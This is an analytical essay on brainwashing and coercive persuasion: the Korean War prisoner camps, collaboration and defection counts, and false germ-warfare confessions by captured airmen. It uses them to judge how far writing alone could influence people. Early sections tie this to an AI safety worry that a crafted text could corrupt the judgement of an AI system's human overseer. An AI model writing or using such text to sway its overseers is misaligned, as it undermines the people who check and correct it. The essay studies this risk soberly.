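# Brainwashing, coercive persuasion and cult recruitment as evidence on how far people can be influenced

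## What brainwashing was said to be, and how to tell whether it worked

Brainwashing is the popular name for a supposed power to replace a person's beliefs against their will. An American journalist popularised the word in English in 1950, and its meaning came mainly from two sets of events. In the early 1950s, Chinese Communist captors put thousands of prisoners of war in Korea, and some Western civilians in prisons in China, through programmes of lectures, confession and group criticism. From the 1970s, parents, journalists and some psychologists applied the word to groups commonly called cults, which scholars more neutrally call new religious movements. Some of these groups recruited young people at residential workshops.

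In all these settings, one party controlled nearly everything around a person. It decided whom they met, what they read and heard, and how they spent the day, and in the prisons it also decided whether they ate and whether they were safe. A writer has none of this power over a reader. If captors and sects converted few people even with that much control, how much can writing alone influence someone? The question comes up in AI safety, where some people worry that a well-chosen text could reliably corrupt the judgement of an overseer, a person whose judgements are used to train or check an AI system.

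But "converted few" can mean several things, and much of the dispute about brainwashing comes from people counting different things under the same name.

### How the word caught on in English

Edward Hunter, an American journalist who had worked in wartime intelligence, published an article in the Miami Daily News on 24 September 1950 headlined "'Brain-Washing' Tactics Force Chinese into Ranks of Communist Party". He followed it with a book, *Brain-washing in Red China*, in 1951. Hunter took the word from the Chinese *xinao*, literally "wash brain", which he had heard from refugees in Hong Kong. He later told a congressional committee that he was the first person to write the word in any language.

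Shapiro (2014), in *Antedating of "Brainwashing"*, reported that newspapers had already used "brain washing" since at least the start of 1950 for the Chinese Communist practice of publicly confessing one's faults, and that American papers had still older uses with no Communist connection. The Chinese word was half a century old by then. Mitchell (2019), in *China and the Political Myth of 'Brainwashing'*, traces it to reformers who wrote after Japan defeated China in 1895. Chinese tradition held that people think with the heart, but these reformers had accepted the Western medical teaching that people think with the brain, so they adapted an older phrase for moral renewal, "washing the heart". Li Shiji, in an essay of 1899, wanted to wash "the millennia of dregs and filth" out of his countrymen's brains. In a science fiction story of 1904, the heroine opens a series of brain-washing institutes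 to wake the nation up.

All of these writers thought a washed brain was a good thing to have. The existence of a Chinese word is not evidence of a Chinese technique. Mitchell's evidence suggests that the word still didn't refer to any particular technique of indoctrination in the late 1940s, and in 1965 Peng Zhen, a member of the Chinese Politburo, called it an American expression. The history suggests that the Chinese did not use that name for what they were doing, though Hunter maintained that they knew they were brainwashing people and were hiding the name.

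Hunter was vague about the technique itself. In *The history of brainwashing*, Pick quotes him calling it "more akin to witchcraft with its incantations, trances, poisons and potions", with an air of science about it. Pick thinks Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) had prepared readers for the idea. People also remembered Nazi propaganda, and surgeons were making large claims for lobotomy.

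During the Korean War, captured Americans made broadcasts praising the enemy and signed peace petitions, and some airmen confessed to germ warfare. When the war ended, twenty-one American prisoners refused to go home. Bauer, in *Brainwashing: Psychology or Demonology?* (1957), pointed out that the fraction who defected was exceedingly small. But much of the public and the press could not believe that even one American would fall for Communist propaganda, or collaborate, without some unnatural influence. So they took every collaborator as proof of brainwashing, even if he had ordinary reasons, which in the camps included hunger and lack of sleep. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, said in 1953 that a brain under Communist influence became a phonograph playing someone else's disc. Mitchell remarks that this was a convenient way to deny that anyone on the other side might believe what they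 said.

People soon applied the word to many other things. The CIA's *Brainwashing from a Psychological Viewpoint* lists mass education, thought control in the Soviet satellites and ordinary interrogation among what people already called brainwashing. *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (Lifton, 1961) mentions a prominent American who came back from Moscow reporting that the Russians were brainwashing expectant mothers to prepare them for natural childbirth.

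### Brainwashing, thought reform and coercive persuasion

The researchers who interviewed released prisoners wanted narrower terms. Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist, used "thought reform", a translation of the official Chinese name for the programme. It combined confession, in which a person exposed and renounced past and present "evil", with re-education, in which the Party remade that person in the Communist image. The Party used it mainly on Chinese people, in universities, offices, prisons and special "revolutionary colleges", and Lifton regarded what the prisoners in Korea went through as an export version.

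Edgar Schein, a psychologist who had examined prisoners on their release from Korea, describes in *Brainwashing* the ordinary form the practice took within China. Study groups of ten or twelve people met in every village, school, factory and jail. Members had to raise doubts about the official view, and everyone else then argued for that view until the group agreed. Schein doubted that the Chinese had arrested any Westerner in order to reform him, and saw reform as a routine part of imprisonment there.

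In *Coercive Persuasion*, Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961) replace the word "brainwashing" with Schein's own term, "coercive persuasion", because "brainwashing" suggested a scientific programme that breaks a prisoner's mind, empties it and fills it with new beliefs. The American civilians they studied had not gone mad, and much of what went on in the cells was argument between people who really did disagree. The prisoners could not walk away from these arguments, so "they were coerced into allowing themselves to be persuaded". Schein and colleagues also found no sign that the Chinese or the Soviets had drawn on Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes, which popular writers most often credited. The two regimes used different methods. Soviet police traditionally kept a prisoner alone, while the Chinese put him in a cell with others who were further along in their reform.

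The term we choose affects what we can find out. "Brainwashing" refers to a result and implies a method, so a failed brainwashing is almost a contradiction, and people don't think to count the failures. "Coercive persuasion" refers only to what one party does to another, which leaves open how often it works.

### Four outcomes under one name

Schein and colleagues note that when two prisoners sign the same confession, one may have signed out of plain opportunism while the other has come to see his whole life differently. The confession alone doesn't show which happened. Reports of successful brainwashing cover at least four different outcomes, which require different evidence.

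**Compliance** is doing or saying what is demanded, whatever one believes. In the Korean camps, a prisoner might have to stand before his company and criticise himself for spitting in a forbidden place. Schein reports that the man usually managed to use enough slang to make fun of the procedure. The captors got a public confession but no change of belief. The sociologist Erving Goffman concluded in a 1957 seminar paper that changes in behaviour in closed institutions generally reflect public compliance more than any basic change of attitude. The Bureau of Social Science Research's *An Annotated Bibliography on Prisoner Interrogation, Compliance and Resistance* (1963) summarises his paper. In 1955 an American admiral proposed telling servicemen to confess to anything their captors liked, and having the government announce to the world that it had told them to do so.

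Situational belief change is harder to recognise, because the person sincerely holds the belief at the time. Some American civilians released from Chinese prisons told the press in Hong Kong that they had been spies, had deserved their punishment and had been treated leniently. Schein and colleagues found no evidence of spying and considered the imprisonment brutal. Between a few weeks and a year after release, several of them reconsidered the experience and concluded that they had given in under force, so someone who interviewed them only at the border would have recorded them as converts.

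Conversion means a change of belief that lasts after the pressure ends, so only a later interview can establish it. Schein and colleagues interviewed their subjects three to five years after release. A very small number still judged themselves by standards they had learned in prison, to the point of worrying about an indulgence like buying some prints. Even these people may not have been what the Chinese had wanted. They had become severe critics of American society, but the interviewers did not find that they had switched their basic loyalty to the Communists, and none seemed to have attached themselves to a political group.

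That last detail separates conversion from long-term membership, which means still belonging to a group after some stated time. A person can convert without joining a group, or belong to one for years without believing much, because leaving would mean losing their family, their income or their hope of salvation. Members of the Chinese study groups could hardly resign, and defectors told Western researchers that people often took part in the discussion and self-criticism only superficially. Membership is usually the easiest thing to count in a new religious movement, but it reflects some mixture of belief, habit and the difficulty of leaving.

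### Out of how many?

A rate depends on its denominator as well as on the outcome being counted. In an invented example, recruiters approach 1,000 people in the street. Of these, 100 come to a workshop, 20 of the 100 join the group, and 10 are still members two years later.

Those 10 people are 1% of everyone approached, 10% of those who attended and 50% of those who joined. Using correct arithmetic, a newspaper could report that the group keeps half its recruits, and a defender of the group could reply that 99% of people are immune to it.

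The three figures suit different questions. The first shows how much danger a street recruiter poses to a passer-by, the second comes nearest to measuring the workshop's effect, and the third measures how well the group keeps its members. The hundred who attended the workshop chose to come, and they were probably more curious or lonelier than the nine hundred who kept walking, so we can't infer from the 10% that it would recruit a tenth of the general public. Some of those who joined might also have joined something similar that year without the workshop, and we can't tell how many without a comparison group. A joining rate, the share of people exposed to recruitment who become members, therefore means little unless we know who was exposed.

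The prison cases have the same problem. Several thousand prisoners of war met a fairly mild version of thought reform. Several hundred Western civilians were held in Chinese prisons, but many of those prisons were inefficient or did not seriously attempt reform. Schein guessed that perhaps no more than 50 Westerners ever got the full treatment. A handful of lasting changes is a noticeable share of 50 but a tiny share of several thousand. Schein and colleagues picked the fifteen subjects interviewed in *Coercive Persuasion* because they had met the full force of the programme and either changed or held out. This is a sensible way to study how people change, but it cannot show how often they do.

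The numerator can also vary. Schein notes that estimates of how many American prisoners collaborated at least once ran from 10% to 70%, depending on what counted as collaboration, and he thought the figures close to meaningless. Bauer also thought no one could ever determine how many had collaborated. It is unclear, for example, whether a prisoner who signed a peace petition was collaborating, since he may well have been in favour of peace.

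### A strong claim and a weak claim

The word "brainwashing" has been used for two quite different claims. The strong claim is that some method can convert nearly anyone. Hunter makes this claim in his more excited passages, and Lifton was referring to it when he wrote of the popular image of an "all-powerful, irresistible, unfathomable, and magical" technique. The weak claim is that some people can be changed greatly under some conditions.

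One well-documented convert is enough to establish the weak claim, and the civilians who still held to their prison standards years later more or less do so. The strong claim is that most people who get the full treatment will change, whatever they were like beforehand, and will stay changed after they leave. Establishing that takes a conversion rate, not a collection of individual cases. Low conversion among prisoners who sat through a few dull lectures is poor evidence against it, since a defender can always reply that those men never got the full treatment. Schein gives no rate for the prisoners who did. He called successful brainwashing "a rare outcome" among the imprisoned Westerners as a whole, but most of them had been in inefficient prisons or had not seemed important enough to reform. He also thought that even a highly effective prison could genuinely change a prisoner's attitudes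 only if the prisoner was already predisposed to it, and if he was right, the strong claim is false.

Researchers who reject the strong claim sometimes write as if they accept it. Lifton calls thought reform "one of the most powerful efforts at human manipulation ever undertaken" within a page of denying that it is irresistible. Schein's paper concludes that the methods were neither new nor irresistible, but earlier it calls the unanimous opinion of a whole cell "virtually impossible to resist psychologically". The two views are compatible, because a man may be unable to dismiss what everyone around him thinks, and may give in on a great deal, but still return to his old opinions when he has other company.

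More recent writers also tend to defend something closer to the weak claim. Rebecca Lemov, a historian of science interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Brainwashing?* (2025), argues that brainwashing never went away and that elements of it are present in cults, social media and AI. That may well be true, but it doesn't show how often these techniques succeed.

The two claims differ even more when applied to text. The weak claim requires only that a piece of writing can greatly change some readers in some circumstances, which few people would deny. A text that reliably corrupted overseers would be much closer to the strong claim, and it would have to work without imprisoning readers, starving them or surrounding them with people who all agree. The same applies to the worry that a message somewhere in HCH, an idealised tree in which a person answers a question with help from copies of that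 person, could corrupt whoever reads it.

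## American prisoners in the Korean War camps

Several thousand Americans went through a mild version of thought reform in Korea, and military intelligence agencies screened everyone who returned. The counts are therefore better than those for the civilians in Chinese prisons, though interpreting them takes some care.

Schein talked to returning prisoners at Inchon in August 1953 and then on a ship taking them home. He published his account in a 1956 article, which Winn (1983) summarises at length in *The Manipulated Mind*, and he also covered the same material in *Brainwashing*. The other main account is *POW: The Fight Continues After the Battle* (1955), by the Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War, which the US Secretary of Defense appointed after the war.

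### Capture and the first winter

China entered the war in October 1950, and most of the American prisoners were captured during the retreat that followed. Their treatment depended partly on who captured them. North Korean soldiers often bound prisoners' hands with rope or wire, beat men who fell on the march, and shot some of them. The committee describes one column of 700 men that lost 500 before reaching its camp.

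The Chinese might greet a captured American with a handshake and the words "Congratulations, you have been liberated". According to Schein, they then explained their "lenient policy". They regarded prisoners as misguided people whom capitalists had tricked into fighting, and they would treat a prisoner as a brother if he listened, studied and showed his sincerity by cooperating. A prisoner who refused to learn could expect harsh treatment and might never go home. Many prisoners had no clear idea why they were in Korea, so they were willing at first to listen to talk of peace.

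Despite this leniency, the Chinese marched prisoners north for up to two weeks at a time with little food, and made them sing Communist songs on the way. They then held them in temporary camps without enough shelter, medicine or warm clothing. The men competed for the scarce supplies, and the Chinese offered more to anyone who seemed willing to cooperate. The Chinese were also sympathetic about the shortages, which they blamed on United Nations bombing of their supply lines. Schein thought this sympathy harmed the prisoners because it left them without a common enemy to unite against.

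Schein says that more than 40% of the prisoners died within six months of capture. That may well be right for those captured that winter, but it cannot be right for all the Americans, since the committee puts their deaths over the whole war at 38%.

### How the permanent camps worked

In the spring of 1951 the Chinese moved the prisoners into permanent camps along the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border. Food, shelter and medical care improved sharply. Schein's description of the organised programme mostly begins here. The Chinese first took away the prisoners' leaders, moving out the officers and later the sergeants and corporals. They put the lowest-ranking or most cooperative soldiers in charge of squads, and explained that rank meant nothing under Communism. When a new leader emerged among the remaining men, the Chinese usually found and removed him too. They banned any activity they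 had not organised, including religious services.

Even before the Chinese separated prisoners by rank, they had ways of turning officers and men against each other. They might tell a senior officer to sign a peace petition and order his troops to sign it, and threaten to punish the whole group if he refused. If he tried to negotiate a compromise to keep his men alive, junior officers often took him for a collaborator and stopped obeying him. In a later paper, *Roles—Not Rules—for the POW* (1963), Schein asks how a senior officer can know whether the Chinese are bluffing when they threaten to shoot one man in ten.

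Informers made it hard for the men to trust one another. The Chinese recruited many of them and let the prisoners know that they had heard even private conversations, so a man could not be sure of his best friend. An interrogator would also get a stubborn prisoner to copy out answers from a manual the Chinese already had, which probably seemed harmless to the prisoner. The interrogator could then show the pages to a friend of the prisoner, who would recognize the handwriting, as proof that the prisoner had talked.

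The Chinese held back most letters from home and delivered those that contained bad news or nothing of interest. They usually told a man who asked about his mail that none had come and that his family must have abandoned him. They sent his own letters only if he included some peace propaganda. According to Winn's summary, some men made propaganda broadcasts just to let their relatives know they were alive. Other prisoners shunned these men, concluding that they had gone over to the enemy. Because they then had no friends left to lose, many of the outcasts began to cooperate in earnest.

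Every day, prisoners had to attend two or three hours of lectures and then take part in a discussion supervised by an instructor or a cooperative prisoner. The lectures were poor, and one speaker claimed that very few Americans owned cars. Prisoners responded better to the appeal for peace and to some of the personal work. Interrogators had the men write their life stories, then blamed each misfortune in them on the American political system. Schein says this appealed to drifters, malcontents and men who had joined the Army because nothing else had worked out.

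The committee blamed ignorance for much of the trouble. Many prisoners were teenagers who had never heard of Karl Marx, and the instructors sometimes knew more American history than they did. The Chinese had high hopes for the factory workers, but one worker told the committee that they had "heard all that guff before" back home. Biderman notes in *Captivity Lore and Behavior in Captivity* that very few former prisoners of war had seriously considered that they might be captured.

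American speakers did make an impression. The Chinese sent a few captured airmen round the camps to say that they had dropped germ bombs, and some prisoners who had dismissed the charge as propaganda began to wonder about it when they heard it from their own officers.

Cooperation usually started with something small. The Chinese gave prizes of food for essays in the camp newspaper, and the most pro-Communist essay always won. According to Global Dashboard, a blog that quotes Schein, a man would usually admit that America had some faults, then write out and sign a list of them, then read the list to a discussion group or over the radio. Schein thought that only a few men avoided collaboration altogether, and that most collaborated by doing things that seemed trivial to them.

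A man who went further became a "progressive". He wore a peace dove in his lapel and got extra food, more freedom to move about and something like a normal social life again. The "reactionaries" who kept resisting were put to hard labour in separate compounds, and some fared much worse. Winn lists punishments from official American and British reports, including confinement in a box five feet by three by two, where one soldier spent six months. Everyone who had lived through the first winter also knew that their captors were prepared to let them die.

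### What the totals show

The committee counted 7,190 Americans captured, 6,656 of them from the Army. Of these 7,190, 2,730 died, 4,428 came home and 21 refused to go home. Screening raised questions about the conduct of 565 of the men who returned, and investigators cleared 373 of them or dropped their cases. That left at most 192 men, or 1 in 23 of those who returned, whom the services could charge with serious offences.

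The committee's totals don't add up. Subtracting the dead and the returned from the 7,190 captured leaves 32 men, but only 21 refused repatriation. Later government tables give consistent figures of 7,140 captured, 2,701 dead, 4,418 returned and 21 who refused. The revised tables have 29 fewer dead and 10 fewer returned, and they no longer include the 11 unexplained men. On either set of figures, the 21 equal about 0.5% of the number who returned and about 0.3% of everyone captured.

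The figure of 192 doesn't measure how many men were successfully brainwashed, because the charges were mostly for other conduct, including homicide, informing on fellow prisoners and treasonable collaboration. One sergeant was accused of stealing a wallet from a dying man and leaving another prisoner in the snow to die. An enlisted man had run a spy network in his camp, a job he had asked for. The services also brought no court-martial where they found evidence of duress or brainwashing, so evidence that the captors' methods had caused a man's behaviour was a reason to leave him out of the count.

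The committee itself thought the number of sincere converts was "infinitesimal". Schein says there was "virtually none" of what he calls ideological conversion.

### Who cooperated and who resisted

The psychologist Julius Segal completed the most detailed study of the prisoners' behaviour in 1956. *The Code of Conduct* (Wolters, 1971), a thesis by an Air Force officer, describes its design and results. Segal's team reviewed the personal histories and camp conduct of 3,323 returned Army prisoners and sorted them into three groups. About 15% were "participators", men whom the authorities had recommended for court-martial or dishonourable discharge. About 5% were "resisters", who had been recommended for a decoration or had carried out at least two distinct acts of resistance. The other 80% were "middle men", whose files contained either conflicting evidence or little that was discreditable.

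Fifteen per cent of 3,323 is about 500 men, close to the 565 whose conduct the services questioned. The two groups probably overlap heavily. If so, Segal's 15% measures early suspicion, and most of these men were never charged.

The team compared 238 participators, 138 resisters and 203 middle men more closely. The participators did not differ significantly from the resisters in age, education, civilian occupation, religion, rank, region or length of service, although many Americans, and perhaps the team, had expected them to be a recognisable type. Over three quarters of the participators had met with little or no threat or physical abuse, and only 3% had suffered severe mistreatment. The resisters got most of the abuse, generally because they had resisted.

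Participators and resisters did differ in how they responded to rewards. The captors' promises influenced 92% of the participators but did not influence 90% of the resisters. This finding is partly circular, because a man who wrote articles in return for cigarettes would count both as a participator and as someone influenced by rewards. Still, it fits the other evidence. The participators came home in better physical health than the resisters, though they had been no healthier when they went in. The resisters had fewer neurotic symptoms on their return.

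Only the middle men had a distinct background. On average they were less intelligent, less educated and less experienced as soldiers than the other two groups, and they had been less active in sports and were less often married. In the camps they were more often alone. Most seem to have got through by attracting as little attention as possible. Schein saw the same in the men he examined, who had withdrawn into a kind of emotional shell and did just enough of what the Chinese asked to stay alive. Some took weeks or months after release to feel comfortable with other people again.

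Schein also compared collaborators with resisters and, in an account that Wolters summarises too, described the collaborators' reasons in more detail. Some were opportunists, and some were afraid. Others had persuaded themselves that they were infiltrating the enemy to collect intelligence. Only one group sincerely believed they were doing the right thing. These men tended to be younger and less intelligent, and often came from poor areas or minority groups. They felt they had failed at home, and the Chinese gave them a status they had never had.

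Schein's resisters also varied. Some had secure ties to a group or strong religious or ethical principles, while others had always resisted any authority, including the Army's. A few were anxious men who badly wanted to collaborate and overreacted against the wish. Farber, Harlow and West (1957) report in *Brainwashing, Conditioning, and DDD (Debility, Dependency, and Dread)* that Lifton likewise found marked antisocial tendencies in a large share of the most aggressive resisters.

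Schein's description of the sincere collaborators seems to conflict with Segal's finding that background made no difference. Both could be right if the sincere collaborators were rare. A few dozen young men from poor areas would hardly change the average of a group made up mostly of opportunists and frightened men.

### The twenty-one who stayed

The armistice gave prisoners a choice about going home. On 24 September 1953, according to the Korean War Educator, the Communist side finished handing over 359 men who had refused to return to Indian troops, who held them while representatives of their own side had a chance to change their minds. Nearly all of these men were South Koreans. Twenty-three were Americans, and two of those changed their minds before the deadline. (Far more of the Chinese prisoners in United Nations hands refused to go home.)

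The committee believed that few of the remaining 21 were sincere converts, and attributed their decision to stay to opportunism, expediency and fear of reprisal. Some had been accused of informing on other prisoners, which gave them a reason not to travel home with those men. The Army promised in a broadcast that anyone who came back would not be charged with desertion. It made no such promise about informing, and it court-martialled both men who changed their minds.

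Schein thought the captors had deliberately used this fear. In his 1963 paper he describes them telling a man who had cooperated a little that he was now a criminal at home and might as well stay. Schein held American policy partly responsible, because it required the men to tell interrogators nothing beyond name, rank, number and date of birth. Hardly anyone managed this, so nearly everyone had broken the rule and could be made to feel guilty.

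Farber and colleagues also doubted that all 21 men had really converted. The committee and the Army had an interest in saying so, because losing a few informers was less embarrassing for the government than losing a few believers in Communism. The first three men left China in 1955, and most of the others followed over the next decade or so, though a few settled there for good. This suggests that most of them had not made a lasting commitment to life under Communism. It doesn't show what they believed in 1953, because a sincere convert could also have been disappointed by China.

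### Kinkead and Biderman

Many Americans were more troubled by the collaborators than by the 21. Wolters found that early in the war over 70% of New York Times reports about prisoners concerned enemy atrocities, while by 1954 over 76% concerned misbehaviour by the prisoners. The journalist Eugene Kinkead argued in the New Yorker that the prisoners' conduct was evidence of a massive moral collapse, which he blamed on the men's own weakness and ultimately on the institutions that had brought them up.

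The sociologist Albert Biderman replied in *March to Calumny* (1963). According to Time's review of the book, *Collaboration in Korea*, he argued that American prisoners in Korea had behaved as well as prisoners generally have anywhere. He accused certain military officials of issuing grossly exaggerated estimates of collaboration to prove that the Army needed more discipline.

A good deal of this quarrel is about which of the following figures to use.

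| What the man did, or what happened to him | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated to some degree (Wolters) | not given | over 70% of prisoners |
| Acted as an informer or propagandist (Wolters) | not given | nearly a third of prisoners |
| Drew a recommendation for court-martial or dishonourable discharge (Segal, Army only) | about 500 | 15% of Army returnees studied |
| Came under question in the screening (committee) | 565 | 12.8% of those who returned |
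| Remained chargeable with a serious offence (committee) | at most 192 | 4.3% of those who returned |
| Refused to go home | 21 | equal to 0.5% of those who returned |

The escape and death rates are weak evidence about the prisoners' character, though Kinkead's side can also cite them. None of the Americans escaped, but Schein says that many tried, and that a Westerner stood out among Koreans and the Chinese soon caught most of them. 38% of the Americans died, compared with 11% of American prisoners in the Second World War. The committee thought that some men died because discipline had broken down and the strong took food from the sick. But the captors had worked hard to break down that discipline, and cold, hunger and untreated wounds would have killed a great many well-disciplined men.

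This evidence favours Biderman's argument, although his comparison with prisoners in other wars is hard to check because armies have rarely investigated their returning prisoners so thoroughly. The committee's own defence of the men was weaker, because it compared the 1 in 23 suspected of serious misconduct during a few years in a camp with the 1 in 15 Americans who had been arrested for any reason at any point in their lives.

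Who was right matters less for the question of how far people can be influenced. Kinkead's complaint was that the prisoners gave in too easily, and it did not depend on their having become Communists. A man who makes a broadcast for extra food is complying, whatever we think of his character.

### Why so few converted

The captors had near-total control over the prisoners' environment, and Farber and colleagues found it "rather surprising" that the captors had not converted more people. By Segal's figures, this control produced a lot of cooperation, and Farber and colleagues point out that 95% of the Army men did not actively resist. Very few seem to have changed their beliefs.

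The first reason to distrust that result is that so many men died before anyone could ask them what they believed. We don't know which way this biases the figures. Cooperative men got more food and medicine, so resisters may have been more likely to die, but men who had lost hope may also have died sooner. The bias probably doesn't matter much. Even if the dead would have refused to go home at ten times the survivors' rate, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would add about 130 men to the 21, for a total of about 2% of everyone captured. Many of the dead also died before the permanent camps opened, so they never went through the full programme.

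Concealment is a more serious problem. The men Schein interviewed were on their way home to an investigation. Anyone found to have collaborated voluntarily would lose the special compensation for time in captivity and might go to prison. A man who had come to believe some of what he heard in the lectures therefore had good reason to hide it, and the counts would miss him if he did. The 21 who refused to return aren't an upper limit on the number of converts either, because a convert might still want to see his family. "Virtually none" is therefore a judgement by interviewers who had a lot of experience with these men, and it could be too low. But the true number would have to be many times higher before the indoctrination looked successful.

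It is also unclear how hard the captors were trying to convert prisoners. The committee described the camp schools as part of a mass programme to win converts for international Communism. Schein thought instead that the Chinese indoctrinated prisoners more or less as a matter of routine, and mainly wanted petitions, broadcasts and confessions they could use against the United States. They did well at this, and could do so without changing anyone's mind. I find Schein's reading more convincing, since captors who badly wanted converts would presumably have found better lecturers.

 

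The way the camps were run may also have worked against conversion. In the Peking prison, where most of the cases of apparent conversion came from, a Westerner's cellmates did much of the persuading. In the Yalu camps, the Chinese instead broke up any group that formed. This made the men easier to manage, but it left most of them without a group of believers to join. After each day's lecture, a prisoner went back to a hut full of men who mostly thought it naive and inaccurate, even if he didn't trust any of them enough to say so.

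## False confessions by captured American airmen

The captors in Korea made special efforts to get airmen to confess to germ warfare. On 22 February 1952 North Korea's foreign minister charged that American aircraft were scattering insects infected with plague, cholera and other diseases. Two weeks later his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, said that 448 American aircraft had done the same over north-east China in six days. The two governments held many airmen, but Leitenberg (2016), in *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons*, points out that neither ever claimed to have shot down a plane carrying such weapons.

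Time reported in 1953 that by the last months of the war, the Chinese were distributing films and tape recordings of detailed confessions by American officers. One Marine colonel named the types of aircraft, the airfield where they loaded their bombs, and the road in western Korea along which the target towns lay.

These confessions are easier to interpret than the peace petitions because an airman knew whether he had dropped germ bombs. If he said he had when he hadn't, he was complying, unless he had somehow come to believe it.

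### Evidence that the confessions were false

Airmen retracted their confessions after their release. Four Air Force officers, two of them colonels, gave the United Nations sworn statements describing their captors' efforts to get confessions. The Soviet delegate replied that the Americans had used horrible methods of pressure to get these retractions, according to the record of the United Nations' *First Committee, 653rd Meeting* (1953). A week later, in *Cable from Mao Zedong to Kim Il Sung* (1953), Mao proposed answering the American charge of torture by publishing the confessions of 19 airmen, with recordings and photographs.

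The Soviet delegate was partly right. A returning officer had good reason to retract a confession whether or not it was true, so the retractions alone don't prove that the confessions were false.

Evidence from the Communist side is more persuasive. Copies of twelve Soviet documents became public in 1998. In one, a May 1953 resolution addressed to Mao, the Soviet leadership called the germ-warfare accusations "fictitious" and promised to punish the Soviet officials who had helped fabricate the proof. Sceptics objected that the documents were copies and that they came out of a power struggle after Stalin's death. Since then, a Russian archive has published one of the twelve in full, and Leitenberg reproduces further records showing that the Soviet leadership took up the matter in April 1953.

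Wu Zhili, who ran the Chinese army's health service in Korea, left a memoir that a Chinese journal published in 2013, after his death. He wrote that his staff had found no plague, cholera or victims of a germ attack, and he called the germ warfare allegation a false alarm. He commented sarcastically on how the camp staff had obtained the airmen's confessions: "I really admire the persuasion work." Leitenberg adds that the only germ weapon the United States had produced by then was a wheat disease.

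Some writers still hold that the confessions were true. Jeffrey Kaye's *CIA, MKULTRA and the Cover-up of U.S. Germ Warfare* argues that American officials manipulated the men into retracting them. Endicott and Hagerman's *United States Biological Warfare during the Korean War* quotes a 1997 letter from a former head of Australia's foreign ministry, whose successor had told him that Washington admitted using such weapons, though only as an experiment. The letter is a secondhand account recalled after 45 years, which is weak evidence against the Soviet resolution, and the confessions were almost certainly false.

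### How many men signed

The broadest evidence comes from Biderman's 1957 paper, *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War*, which draws on long interviews with the men after their return. The Chinese returned 235 Air Force men, 15 of them two years after the armistice. About half of the 235 had faced attempts to extort a false confession from them. At least one other airman died during such an attempt.

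Biderman doesn't say how many of the 118 confessed. Two official American counts do, for germ warfare only:

| Source | Men pressed | Signed | Did not sign | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Mayo, speaking for the United States at the UN in 1953 | at least 107 | 36 | 40 | 34% |
| Defense committee, 1955 | 78 | 38 | 40 | 49% |

Mayo's figures come from Time's *A Story of Blood*, and the later ones from the Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War. The two sets agree closely on how many men signed and how many refused, and differ mainly because Mayo's total includes 31 more men who fall into neither group. Without those men, 47% of Mayo's airmen signed.

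Dividing the committee's 38 by Biderman's 118 would be a mistake because the two figures cover different groups. Biderman counted only Air Force men who came home, and he included attempts to extort any kind of false confession, not just confessions to germ warfare. Some of the men who signed germ-warfare confessions were Marines.

By either official count, between a third and a half of the airmen pressed to confess to germ warfare signed a confession. That is far above the 15% of Army prisoners whom Segal classed as participators, but most of those men had faced little threat or abuse.

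Official bodies also disagreed about whether to call this brainwashing. The committee thought the captors had used brainwashing to get some of the confessions, but had not used it on most prisoners and had not used drugs. A 1956 Senate inquiry concluded that the popular idea of brainwashing was wrong and that the Communists had no remarkable new psychological techniques. The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *Communist Treatment of Prisoners of War* (1972) summarises that finding, but the subcommittee's chairman wrote in its introduction that most American prisoners in Korea had undergone "brainwashing" or mental conditioning.

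### Making a prisoner comply and teaching him what to say

Biderman thought the confessions seemed mysterious because people did not distinguish between wearing down a prisoner's resistance and teaching him a role. The interrogators did both at once.

The Chinese wore men down with pressures that police and inquisitors had used for centuries, and they used them on airmen for many purposes, including ordinary military intelligence. Biderman found that outright violence was neither necessary nor particularly effective. Attempts to get a confession were especially likely to fail completely when interrogators beat the man. Fear of violence did matter, and so did forcing men to stand or sit at attention for very long periods, a form of torture that many airmen endured.

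These confessions were so strange because prisoners had to learn a particular way of confessing. The interrogators wanted more than a short signed admission. They wanted a man to describe his crimes in detail, treat them as typical of his whole life and as part of a larger American conspiracy, and then repent and thank his patient captors for his new political understanding. They seldom told him any of this. He had to work out what he was supposed to have done, invent it from details of his own life, and make it fit both other prisoners' invented stories and his captors' peculiar ideas about the US Air Force.

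This took a long time, two years for one man. Some of the delay that looked like resistance was confusion, because the prisoner couldn't tell what his captors wanted. When a man worked it out, he often felt satisfaction, which was rare in that setting. An outsider who saw him then might easily have mistaken his relief for conversion.

The North Koreans, who had not learned the Chinese method, told men what to sign and got false confessions faster. Biderman inferred that propaganda was not always the main purpose. The ideological ranting that the Chinese demanded probably made the confessions less convincing abroad, and he thought the interrogators also had to live by the official story. This does not fit easily with Schein's view that the Chinese mainly wanted material to use against the United States. Both could be right if senior officials wanted propaganda and their interrogators had to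 produce it in the approved style.

### Debility, dependency and dread

Biderman's distinction does not explain why a loyal officer would start to learn the part. Farber and colleagues offered an explanation based on what psychologists then knew about learning. They described the prisoner's condition as debility, dependency and dread. Debility is weakness from hunger, illness and exhaustion. Dependency is helpless reliance on the captor for food, sleep, company and news. Dread is constant fear of death, permanent injury, never going home, harm to one's family, and even failing to satisfy the interrogator.

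In their account, this misery contributes to confession by making any relief extremely rewarding. People tend to repeat whatever they were doing when relief came, largely without deciding to, and prisoners were usually talking. Talking was already a strong habit, because people learn from infancy to talk when they are hungry, hurt or frightened. A man who had been alone for weeks might find even an interrogator's harangue rewarding, because it was at least conversation. Farber and colleagues suggest that the upbringing that makes people fit to live with others also made some prisoners vulnerable.

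The captors could have done all this without understanding any psychology. According to the paper, animal trainers and fairground barkers are often very good at managing behaviour without any theory of it.

Farber and colleagues treat loyalty and courage as tendencies that depend on familiar surroundings to bring them out. The camp lacked those surroundings, so a man's usual attitudes did not appear, but no new ones had replaced them. Their account also predicts that at home, among friends, he would feel and act much as he had before. He might also find his conduct in the camp hard to understand, as many returning prisoners did. This would explain why so much confessing led to very little conversion. The pattern resembles that of some civilians released from Chinese prisons, whose beliefs had changed with their situation.

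The account is plausible, but Farber and colleagues fitted it to the events afterwards and did not test it. They did not measure how weak, dependent or frightened particular airmen were, so when one man signed and another refused, we can't tell whether the second was tougher or had suffered less.

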